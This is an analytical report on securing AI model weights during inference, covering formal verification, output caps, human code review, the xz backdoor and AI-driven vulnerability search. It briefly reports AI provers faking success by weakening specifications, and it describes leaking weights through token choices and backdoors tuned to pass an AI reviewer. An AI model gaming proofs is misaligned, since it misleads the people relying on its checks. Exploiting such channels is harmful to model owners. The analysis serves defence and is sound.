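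Mathematicians still had to confirm that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, which was fairly easy because the conjecture dates from 1859 and takes only a few lines to state. "This server does not leak the weights" has no agreed mathematical form, which causes most of the difficulty in applying proofs to confidential inference.

### What seL4 cost and what it covers

The best-known verified program of substantial size is seL4, the microkernel that Biggs and colleagues used in their study of Linux flaws. It has 8,700 lines of C. Verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

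seL4's developers proved that the C code refines an abstract specification, meaning that the code can do only what the specification allows. If the specification forbids a program to read another program's memory, no sequence of requests can make the kernel permit it. The original proof took several things on trust: the C compiler, the kernel's hand-written assembly code, its start-up code and the processor. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the compiler from that list.

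At seL4's rate of 435 lines per person-year, GIFT's 5,600-line monitor would take about 13 person-years to verify. The 2.4 million lines of Linux and driver code beneath the monitor would take about 5,500 person-years. The second estimate is probably too low, because seL4 was written with proof in mind, unlike Linux and the driver.

Replacing the guest Linux kernel with seL4 would remove a million lines from the code that needs review. But someone would have to port NVIDIA's driver to seL4, and the driver would still handle the weights.

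### How AI has changed the price

Much of the cost of seL4 was skilled labour, and AI now does a large share of that kind of work. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist, used Claude to verify part of the programming language Move. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), this took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Sergey still had to supply the new ideas, and working out how to reason about function calls took two days.

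Later projects were much larger. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in work done with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

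The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a library on many generated inputs to find crashes. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to 239 chosen entry points and to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Other ways of calling the same libraries may still be unsafe.

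Proofs like these would remove many accidental flaws. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors. But the debugging command that returns one weight at a time would pass, because it never crashes and reads only memory it is allowed to read.

Google's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves something closer to secrecy. It verifies security properties of the Signal messaging protocol in the unmodified machine code of its main library. One property is that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are almost five times the length of GIFT's monitor, so for a small program, reading the code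 could take less time than reading everything a proof relies on. Proofs compare better with each further program, because the processor description can be reused.

Working on machine code removes the compiler from the TCB but makes the proofs harder. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers. Before such a program's own code starts, a standard library called glibc runs a long start-up routine. One small step in that routine, comparing two pieces of text, took 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the test machine. A simpler library compiled for RISC-V does the same job in 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

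The proof assumes one specific processor, a kernel that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference with the process. It applies to programs that do one thing at a time and load no libraries while running. A serving process breaks most of those conditions. For example, vLLM loads hundreds of libraries, runs many tasks in parallel and shares buffers with a GPU. Applying these methods to it would take considerable further work.

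### Attempts near AI infrastructure

Some of the code around confidential inference already has proofs. Amazon has proved the correctness of key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart, according to *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026). Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verifying new algorithms in the encryption library that Windows and Azure use. Encryption suits this method well because published standards already specify what the code must compute. A verified library could in principle replace OpenSSL, which NVIDIA's driver seems to use to encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU.

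There is less to report for GPUs. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists a startup, SF-Tensor, that is describing PTX in Lean to prove GPU kernels correct. PTX is an intermediate language that NVIDIA's compilers produce, and NVIDIA's closed software then translates it into the instructions the GPU runs. A proof about PTX would not cover mistakes or malicious changes in that translation. Honeycomb's validator avoids this problem because it examines the compiled GPU kernel, but it checks only memory access.

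A verified compiler would be another way to close the gap. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how CompCert, which compiles C for ordinary processors, showed in 2005 that this was possible. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). An equivalent for NVIDIA's GPUs would need a complete public description of their machine instructions. A verified GPU driver is even further off, and none of the projects in Fonseca's list covers one.

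A smaller test is under way on network code. *High Voltage*, from the research company Galois, describes an attempt to use AI to verify the handshake of WireGuard, an encrypted tunnel built into Linux, in days or weeks instead of years. The handshake is roughly 1,200 lines of code that let two computers identify each other and agree on keys. Galois is using an established set of tools, while the AI company Math, Inc. is attempting the same proof in Lean. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded the project, which is meant to produce either a proof that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol or a detailed account of what stopped the researchers. The description does not report a result.

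RAND has also asked more broadly whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) includes a short description of that work from June.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a facility built around small, verifiable parts and meant to meet Security Level 5. The design divides the system into strictly separated areas connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction. A diode can be an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. If prompts arrive through a diode, no software flaw can send weights back along it. Answers need a separate way out, which still has to be guarded.

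RAND proposes formally verified protocols for the points where data crosses from one area to another. It also recommends purpose-built components with as few features as possible, down to the circuits. This focuses the work of proof where a mistake would do the most harm and the code can be short.

RAND judges that such a facility could be built today with proven technology. Because its software is fixed, its connections are limited and few people may enter, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. Fixed software helps verification, because any change to the code can break the proof, but a company that updates its serving software every week would find that restriction very hard to accept.

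### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as useful as its specification. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on how philanthropists could support formal methods, argues that most existing software has no complete specification. Information about what a program should do is scattered across old emails, bug reports and users' habits, where an AI system writing proofs can't find it. A reader replied that choosing the right boundary makes the problem smaller. It may be hopeless to specify all of Linux, but it is easy to require that no program in a sandbox can write to a file outside it.

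Protecting weights offers a boundary of that sort, though a less tidy one. A rule that no information about the weights may leave would be too strict, since every answer depends on them. A workable rule has to permit the answers and nothing else. Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the answers that a correct model with weights *W* gives to a series of requests *x*, and let *O*(*W*, *x*) be everything an outsider can observe. For any two sets of weights *W* and *W′*, the rule is then:

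if *f*(*W*, *x*) = *f*(*W′*, *x*), then *O*(*W*, *x*) = *O*(*W′*, *x*).

If two models would give the same answers, an outside observer must not be able to tell them apart. The debugging command breaks this rule because it would give different results for two models that give the same answers but differ in a single weight.

Small gaps in the definition of *f* can let the weights leak. A model usually picks each token at random from several likely ones. If the specification accepts any likely token, malicious code can leak the weights bit by bit through its choices, and the proof will still hold. The specification therefore has to state exactly how the server obtains and uses its random numbers. An insider could do more damage through one loosely worded phrase there than through a large amount of malicious code, so the specification needs at least as much scrutiny as the code would have had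 without the proof.

Side channels are hard to handle under this rule because *O* should include response time, power draw and anything else an outsider can measure, but the usual processor models leave these out. seL4's proofs do not cover timing either. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved, but checking it for secret-dependent timing required separate tests. Such tests can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none.

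Proof tools can also have soundness bugs, which can make them accept a proof of something false. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* used an AI model to search five tools and confirmed such bugs in four: z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus. Anthropic's 180 million lines use Rocq and Amazon's work uses Verus. A proof is unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident, but someone who knew of one could use it to get a backdoor approved. Checking the proof with several independent programs, as Lean's users can, makes this much harder.

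AI provers also look for shortcuts. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports false successes during its experiments. The remedy was to freeze the human-written specifications and reject any change that weakened a claim or added to what had to be trusted. These barriers stop the known shortcuts, but the paper acknowledges that an unforeseen one could get past them.

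Closed components are a different problem for proofs than for human readers, because a proof can work on machine code. NVIDIA's missing source code is therefore less of an obstacle than its missing documentation. Nobody outside NVIDIA can prove what the GPU firmware does without knowing what each register does. NVIDIA could write the proofs itself and publish them for customers to check, but it would also have to publish the binaries and a description of the hardware, which it may consider trade secrets.

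### Limiting what can leave

An output limit doesn't require anyone to understand the code. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues places every system that handles the protected weights in a Weight Enclave, which is an isolated network in one building, not a TEE. Hardware at the network's edge limits how fast data can leave. This limit is supposed to prevent theft of the weights even if an attacker controls the software inside and nobody notices.

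The device that enforces the output cap only has to count bits, so it can be far simpler than the software it guards. The cap works equally well against vulnerabilities, backdoors and composition attacks, provided that data cannot leave by any other route.

The time a thief needs to send out the weights is their size divided by the outbound rate. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, which takes about 9 days to send at 10 megabits per second. At 100 kilobits per second it takes about 2.5 years, by which time the model may well be out of date.

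The cap also limits the service. A token of English text averages about four characters, or 32 bits, so a user receiving 100 tokens per second needs 3.2 kilobits per second, not counting encryption and addressing.

| Outbound limit | Time to send one terabyte | Users who can receive answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3.1 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 3,100 |
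| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 31 |

No output cap avoids this trade-off. A terabyte is as much data as 250 billion tokens of text, so a thief who uses all the allowed bandwidth can take a terabyte of weights in the time the service would need to send that many tokens. Suppose a large public service has 1,000 servers that each produce 10,000 tokens per second. Its answers need 320 megabits per second, which is enough to send a terabyte in about seven hours. Giving each server its own small cap doesn't help, because the servers all hold the same weights and a thief can take a different part from each one.

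Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Where that is false, they require other controls. They focus mainly on a developer whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no outside connections, where the assumption is much easier to meet. They do not specify the output limit, leaving it to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker.

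A developer can also reduce the output it needs. The draft suggests removing a model's reasoning before an answer leaves, combining results, or moving data-intensive systems inside the boundary. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, removing the reasoning allows a cap one-tenth as high. Transfers too large for the cap have to leave on encrypted physical media, which makes it hard to train one model across several sites and gives the people who handle the drives and their keys a way around the cap.

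These times assume the thief can fill the whole channel with stolen data, which would interrupt the service and probably attract attention. A more careful thief would hide the weights in normal answers. At one hidden bit per token, the public service above would take about nine days to send out a terabyte, and a thief who could collect only 1% of its answers would need about 2.5 years. Monitoring therefore helps, but only the cap still limits the theft when monitoring fails.

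### What fits under the cap

An output cap protects only large files. A 256-bit encryption key can pass through a 100-kilobit-per-second link in under three milliseconds, and a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from cloud storage needs only that key to read them. The cap therefore does little to protect the weights unless the encrypted copies also stay inside the boundary, or the key stays in hardware that never releases it to software.

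Other valuable secrets, such as users' prompts and notes on how to train a better model, are also small and easy to send out. A page of such notes has perhaps 3,000 characters and would take a quarter of a second to send at 100 kilobits per second. RAND treats these algorithmic insights as a separate asset from the weights, with five security levels of their own and 44 ways an attacker might obtain them.

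A thief may also be able to shrink the weights. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight usually loses some quality, but it halves the file size and the time needed to steal it. A thief who already has an earlier version may need only the changes. If these fit into one gigabyte, sending them out at 100 kilobits per second would take 22 hours.

In distillation, a thief copies a model without stealing its weights, by training another model to imitate its answers. Every answer can be one that the service was supposed to give. At 100 kilobits per second, about 100 billion tokens can leave in a year. The copy would probably be worse than the original but could still be valuable, which is why the SL5 draft lists outputs among the assets to protect.

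An output cap doesn't protect integrity either, because an attacker who wants to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, or make it give subtly wrong answers, needs to send almost nothing out. Proofs can help if they cover the code that loads the weights and computes the answers. Somebody still has to read the code in the large part of the stack that has no proofs.

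## What human reviewers can read and what they miss

Each of these designs leaves code that somebody has to read, from 5,600 lines in GIFT's monitor to about 6 million in an ordinary stack. A small group then approves that code. Their approval means little if they had no time to read the code, and it may not mean much even if they had enough time.

### How long one reading takes

A common recommendation is to read at most 200 lines of code an hour. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) tested this rate on two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose programmers had reviewed their own work. Those who kept to the limit found more than half of the defects in their code. That is a modest result for such slow reading, especially since they already knew what the code was supposed to do.

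Other advice allows a faster pace. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, an account of reviews at Cisco by the company that sold the reviewing tool, recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. When the Cisco reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

Reading is only part of the work of a code review. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) covers 88 inspections of C++ code at Lucent, a telephone equipment maker. Reviewers read the code alone and then met its author to go through it. The median inspection took 22 person-hours per thousand lines, or about one person-hour for every 45 lines.

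Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for four hours a day, 220 days a year, and spends the rest of the time on tests, questions and reports. The reviewer would read 176,000 lines a year. PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM together have 3.16 million lines, so reading them once would take the reviewer about 18 years. Reading GIFT's monitor would take 28 hours, or seven working days.

The table shows how these results change with the rate. A year always means 880 hours of review.

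| Assumption | PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM | All 6 million readable lines | GIFT's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lines an hour | 7 years | 14 years | 11 hours |
| 200 lines an hour | 18 years | 34 years | 28 hours |
| 200 lines an hour, two readers | 36 years | 68 years | 56 hours |
| Lucent's 22 person-hours per thousand lines | 79 years | 150 years | 123 hours |

At any plausible reading rate, five people could review the monitor but not the ordinary stack. But the monitor's figures leave out the 2.4 million lines of Linux and driver code underneath it, which would take almost 14 years to review at 200 lines an hour.

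Large organisations do review code on this scale. Porter and colleagues describe telephone-switch software with 5 million lines, where a typical release added or changed about 500,000. Each release needed roughly 1,500 inspections, with four or more people at each. An AI developer could hire that many reviewers, but it would no longer be relying on a small group. Leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, according to IFP, a US think tank. A single reviewer would take about 5,700 years to review one billion lines, so the developer would also have to keep the enclave separate from the rest of its software.

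Reviewing every change made to vLLM in a year could take longer than reading all of its own code once. If each of the year's 7,500 commits changed 50 lines on average, which is a guess, one person would need just over two years to read the 375,000 changed lines. Reading all 146,000 lines of vLLM's own code would take ten months. An owner who updates once a year should therefore compare the old release directly with the new one, skipping changes that were later overwritten.

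This works only if somebody has already reviewed the old release. Reviewers also have to look beyond the changed lines because, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), a change can break parts of a program that the reviewer doesn't see. The incomplete first fix for vLLM's malicious-file flaw depended on code outside the change.

### What reviewers notice in experiments

Experiments can measure how much reviewers miss, because the researchers know which flaws are in the code. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 web developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

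Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 participants, most of them professional developers, a Java change of about 140 lines (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021). The change contained one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check input. One allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. The other let the code accept a negative number where only a positive one made sense.

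Of the 80 participants whose code contained the SQL flaw, 52 found it (65%). Only 14 of the 66 whose code contained the other flaw did so (21%). The researchers then told those who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. Another 20 found theirs, but 60 still couldn't, even with fewer than 150 lines to search. Some mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

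Reviewers recognised the attack that textbooks describe but mostly missed the one they would have had to work out for themselves. That is worrying for enclave code, because there is little in textbooks about stealing weights through a GPU kernel that normally picks the next token.

What reviewers look for also matters. In Braz and Bacchelli's (2022) survey of about 180 developers, only nine mentioned security when asked what they focused on in reviews. When the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always considered it.

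*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an instruction could change this. Its 150 participants were given a 160-line Java change with two flaws: it wrote users' passwords to a log file, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

| Participants | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| 33 without a security instruction | 3% | 21% |
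| 41 told to look for security problems | 46% | 61% |

Other groups received the same instruction and a security checklist, but the checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the two flaws.

An enclave reviewer has to find leaks in which secret data leaves through a channel that looks routine. A password written to a log is a small example. Only one of the 33 uninstructed participants noticed the logged password, and that person worked at a bank that warned its staff about this exact mistake.

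### What happens in real projects

Field studies show what reviewers do in their ordinary work, though they can't show directly how many flaws remain. Di Biase and colleagues studied Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, and found that about 1% of review comments concerned security. *SeRe* (2026), which summarises this research, adds that Chromium's reviewers often overlooked C++ memory errors. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites a study of 430,000 comments from open-source projects, which found that fewer than 1% concerned security defects.

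A low share of security comments is weak evidence that reviewers miss flaws, because most changes have no security flaw to comment on. But reviewers do miss some. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) examined security defects that escaped review in Chromium OS, a project that requires review of every change.

Ordinary reviews also serve other purposes. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* reports that only 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect of any kind. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites another study of Microsoft, which concluded that reviews there rarely catch deep errors of logic and mainly help to spread knowledge and keep code maintainable. These findings are a reason to distrust an everyday approval as a security check, but they are weaker evidence about an audit whose only purpose is to find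 leaks.

*SeRe* reports a study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects, in which projects with more thorough review had fewer vulnerabilities. The number of reviewers made little difference. This is only a correlation, and projects that review code thoroughly probably do many other things well.

Human reviewers may be paying less attention to the code that AI developers depend on. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter in open-source AI projects on GitHub. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell over the period, whether or not the changes had traces of AI-written code. By the end, 17% of proposed changes had such traces. Fewer comments could mean that the code had improved, but the paper interprets the decline as a sign of reduced attention. An owner who imports these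 projects shouldn't assume that somebody upstream has read every line.

### From short Java changes to GPU drivers

None of the experiments involved a GPU driver, CUDA code or a large C++ library, so their percentages can't predict how often enclave reviewers would succeed. Participants in the two Java experiments were volunteers rewarded with a $5 donation to charity. Professional auditors would have more time and a stronger reason to persist. When Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tried their task on two security engineers, both engineers found both flaws.

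The code would be much harder to review, though. A reviewer could understand the Java changes without reading anything else, but an error in C++ may depend on which part of the program frees a piece of memory and when another part uses it. An error in a driver may depend on how the GPU responds to a register that NVIDIA has never documented.

Some flaws will probably survive review even in short, well-understood code. Biggs and colleagues cite rates of 0.5 to 6 faults per thousand lines, which would mean GIFT's monitor starts with 3 to 34 faults. If two readers each found half of them, and missed faults independently, between one and eight would remain.

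It is optimistic to assume that reviewers miss faults independently, since a fault that is hard for one reader to find is likely to be hard for the next. Porter and colleagues found that teams of two did better than single reviewers, but teams of four did no better than teams of two. Yet reviewers seldom found the same defects when they read alone. If two people search the same code and find different defects, there are probably others that neither has found.

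### Code written to survive a review

The calculation above applies to accidental flaws. Someone who plants a backdoor has read the same advice as the reviewers and knows what they look for. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) uses the term "maliciously misleading code" for source code designed to look harmless while creating a vulnerability. If done well, the vulnerability would look like a mistake even after a reviewer found it, so the person who wrote it could apologise, fix it and plant another.

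*ROSA* (2025) lists backdoors planted in several widely used open-source programs, including the programming language PHP and two file servers. It says people often don't audit software for backdoors at all, because an audit requires long, painstaking inspection by an expert.

The best-documented case is xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. According to the news site CyberScoop, two other personas appeared a few months later and criticised Collin for slow updates, apparently to get Tan accepted as a maintainer. Russ Cox, a programmer at Google, reconstructed the campaign in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

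The pressure worked, and by December 2022 Tan was merging changes alone, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). As co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone's approval, according to The Intercept (2024). Tan also took part in code reviews and took over much of the work of running the project. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight commits with malicious code among a long series of ordinary ones.

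The backdoor went out in version 5.6.0 of xz in February 2024. It interfered with SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Freund (2024) reported it on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after noticing that logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processing power. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. A memory-checking tool had also been giving errors. Freund, who wrote that he was not a security researcher, traced these symptoms to xz. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the new version into their stable releases.

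Someone who carefully read the xz source code might well have missed the backdoor. Most of the malicious code was in compressed files that looked like test data. One line that triggered it was only in the packages that Tan released, not in the project's repository. The script also did nothing unless it detected the conditions of a normal Debian or Red Hat package build.

An enclave owner can close part of this route by building everything from reviewed source and refusing any file that reviewers can't interpret. Freund's lucky discovery is harder to reproduce. He was one of many people running xz on their own machines with their own diagnostic tools, whereas a private enclave runtime has few users and its production version deliberately leaves out such tools. A backdoor that waits for a secret request and then returns a few weights also might not slow anything down.

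### A second approver from the same team

A rule that two people must approve every change would have stopped Tan from adding code alone. Within a company, it also stops an intruder who has stolen one engineer's account, or an employee who tries to add a debugging command on impulse. An attacker would have to recruit or deceive a second person.

Deceiving a colleague may not be difficult. In xz's case, the obvious second approver was Collin, who already trusted Tan. Members of a small team learn the code from each other and share assumptions about it. They also review each other's work every week, so an engineer who rejects a colleague's change on a vague suspicion can expect trouble with the next deadline. A patient insider can earn trust as Tan did, and a company's identity checks don't prevent that.

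How a team chooses the approver greatly affects the chance of catching a hidden flaw. Suppose a malicious engineer has five colleagues. Four would each have an 80% chance of noticing the flaw, and the fifth, who is overworked, would have a 20% chance. If the system picks one at random, the chance of detection is 68%. If the engineer can choose the overworked colleague, it is 20%. A rule requiring two approvals would also give very different protection depending on who picks the reviewers, although the records would look the same.

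Random selection takes almost no effort. A stronger rule would require one approver from outside the team, who reports to a different manager and has time to read the change properly. That person would know the code less well and need longer to review it. For GIFT's monitor, this would add 28 hours at the start and then a review of each update, which is manageable. For PyTorch, it would add years of work, so in practice the outsider would approve changes to code that neither approver had fully read.

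The same applies to later steps. If the two engineers who approved the source also build the program and add its measurement to the key service's list, they could conspire to control all three steps. A team of six has 15 possible pairs. Assigning these jobs to different people would force an attacker to compromise more of them, but the people who check the build would not notice a backdoor in source code that both reviewers had accepted.

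### Reading only the code that matters

Defenders of review can reply that a reviewer doesn't need to read everything and can concentrate on the code that handles keys, loads weights or sends data out. If that were 5% of PyTorch, Transformers and vLLM, it would be 158,000 lines, which one person could read in about 11 months. *Less is More* also suggests that people find far more when they know what they are looking for, and "find every way that weight data can reach an output" is a much clearer task than "review this code".

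Tools can narrow the search further. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) presents Lily, which runs a new version of a program on many generated inputs and traces any suspicious behaviour to the lines that changed. Some of the releases tested differed by millions of lines, but Lily left reviewers with fewer than a dozen to check, and these always included code that revealed the backdoor. Lily looks for things such as hard-coded passwords and hidden remote-access programs, so it might miss a backdoor that hides weights in normal-looking answers.

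Whether a reviewer can safely ignore the other 95% depends on what keeps that code away from the weights. If it runs in a separate process, or outside the trusted boundary as vLLM does under GIFT, the reviewer can check the barrier and skip most of the code behind it. An ordinary serving process has no such barrier, and an attacker would probably put a backdoor in the code reviewers skip rather than in the one file everybody reads.

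Focused review is still worth doing in a process like that because it can find accidental leaks in the code that normally handles the weights, where many of them will be. However, it can't justify a claim that the process contains no backdoor.

The other argument for partial review is deterrence. An employee who adds a backdoor takes a real risk if they know that colleagues read some changes closely and that a permanent record links each line to its author and approvers. If reviewers examine a random 10% of changes in depth and would recognise malicious code half the time, each malicious change has a 5% chance of exposure. An attack that needs eight malicious changes, as the xz attack did, would have about a 34% chance of exposure, which would deter many employees because they could go to prison.

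A state might plant a flaw even if there is a record of who wrote the code, because it can use a contributor whose real identity nobody knows, or an employee who will leave the country before anyone finds the flaw. Deterrence also fails if the flaw passes for an honest mistake, because the person on record then looks like a careless engineer rather than a thief. Identifying the right person after the weights have been stolen also doesn't recover them.

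Owners can measure how good their reviewers are by planting flaws in a test copy of the code, as in the Java experiments, and counting how many the reviewers find. The test should include deliberate flaws written by a skilled engineer who has studied the reviewers' methods. If the group finds only two out of ten, its approval of a release is very weak evidence that the code is safe. Finding nine would be good evidence that the group can catch the kinds of flaws that engineer thought of.

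## What AI reviewers change

In mid-October 2026, AI agents at OpenAI searched 2.8 million lines of the Linux kernel for flaws in 12 hours. A person reading 200 lines an hour, for 880 hours a year, would need about 16 years to read the same code. So reading speed now barely limits the search for accidental flaws. It is less clear how well AI finds flaws hidden on purpose, and even a fast search cannot show that no flaws remain.

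### A search of the Linux kernel

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the October search, in which the agents looked for flaws that let an ordinary user become root, the account that controls the whole machine. The figures below are from Markovic (2026), *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, and OpenNET (2026), *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root*.

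1. Scout agents picked out the security-relevant code that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the kernel.
2. Analyst agents read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws.
3. Triage agents tried to trigger each one inside an isolated virtual machine. In 30 hours they reproduced 1,724, or 74.7%.
4. Other agents turned the most promising flaws into 1,169 working root exploits, which came from 948 distinct flaws.
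5. Agents wrote a patch for each of the 948, and people checked every exploit and patch.

The computing cost was $1,213,430, or about 43 cents per line searched. At that rate, searching all 6 million readable lines of a GPU serving stack would cost $2.6 million, and searching GIFT's 5,600-line monitor about $2,400. Neither figure includes the time of the people who check the results.

Most of these flaws are less urgent in a CVM than on a shared computer, because an attacker must already be running code inside the machine to use them. They matter more when the owner relies on the guest kernel to keep processes apart, as Apple does with its request parser.

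Leaving code out of the kernel helps a lot. OpenAI also tried its exploits in the hardened environment of kernelCTF, a Google competition where attackers can reach much less of the kernel. Only 21 of the root exploits, about 2%, worked there, according to OpenNET. That is still a lot for a single run, since human contestants had demonstrated only 26 there in all of 2026.

### Libraries, browsers and GPU software

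Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the published evidence on AI and software vulnerabilities. Google's Big Sleep agent was reporting previously unknown flaws in real software in 2024. Lbath and colleagues conclude that by October 2025, agents could find, confirm and patch such flaws without human help.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the largest check on accuracy. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. It rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

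That sounds better than the account in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which warns that frontier models produce "a high volume of false positives". In that project, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits checked every finding by hand before sending it to the software's maintainers. Both accounts can be right, because if 9.4% of Anthropic's 6,202 serious reports were false, somebody would have to investigate about 580 false alarms.

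*Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also offers some evidence from PyTorch itself. The researchers used AI agents to look for places where PyTorch's layers disagree about an array. For example, the Python layer may require an array to have a certain shape, while the C++ or CUDA code below uses the array without checking. The researchers gave the agents 40 past PyTorch bug fixes and 16 common types of security weakness. The agents turned these into patterns, found the related code and traced how each array's properties passed from one programming language to the next.

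They found 31 new bugs. PyTorch's maintainers have confirmed 26 and merged 20 of the researchers' patches. Not every bug is a vulnerability, but finding 31 in one research project makes PyTorch's total of 18 CVEs look less reassuring.

There is less evidence about NVIDIA's software. The security company Trend Micro says its AI-assisted platform has found 21 vulnerabilities since mid-2025 in AI infrastructure from NVIDIA, Tencent and others. This shows that such tools can find flaws in NVIDIA's products, but not how thoroughly anyone has searched the GPU driver or CUDA.

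### Reading closed binaries

AI makes closed binaries, such as the user-mode GPU driver, easier to read. A human expert may need days to work out what one part of a binary does, whereas a model can propose names and explanations for thousands of functions. People can then check the functions that handle keys or weights. Google's and Anthropic's proofs about compiled libraries show that AI agents can reason at length about machine code.

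Confirming a suspected flaw is harder. OpenAI's agents could test thousands of candidates in Linux because a virtual machine is easy to start and to replace after a crash. But some flaws in the GPU driver or firmware will appear only on a real GPU in confidential mode. An agent also can't learn from a binary how the chip responds to an undocumented register, so it would have to experiment on the hardware, as Gu and colleagues did. If NVIDIA ships a piece of firmware only in encrypted form, outsiders can't analyse it.

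NVIDIA has the source code, documentation and test hardware. It is among the companies with access to Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic*, a report by Help Net Security. Anthropic wrote in May that most of its partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software, but it gave no figure for NVIDIA. Customers benefit from whatever NVIDIA fixes, but they have to trust its account of how well it searched.

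### Flaws that somebody hid

Agents looking for accidental flaws in Linux can easily tell whether they have succeeded, because an ordinary user either becomes root or doesn't. The debugging command that returns one weight at a time gives no such signal, so a search like OpenAI's could miss it.

An enclave owner could create a signal by loading dummy weights that contain a secret marker and telling the agents to recover the marker by sending requests. The agents might well find the debugging command that way. But they could not trigger a backdoor that requires a long secret password, so they would have to recognise the backdoor by reading the code.

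The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, included a limited test in which contestants' systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities that the organisers had injected into open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues count the results as benchmark evidence, not as evidence about real software. The results are even weaker evidence about backdoors, because the competition needed flaws that contestants had a fair chance of finding, while a spy would want a backdoor to stay hidden.

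A spy working as an engineer, with access to the AI reviewer's model, can also test versions of a backdoor privately and submit the first that passes. If the reviewer catches 95% of hidden flaws, this would take 20 attempts on average. Nobody could try 20 backdoors on a human colleague without attracting attention.

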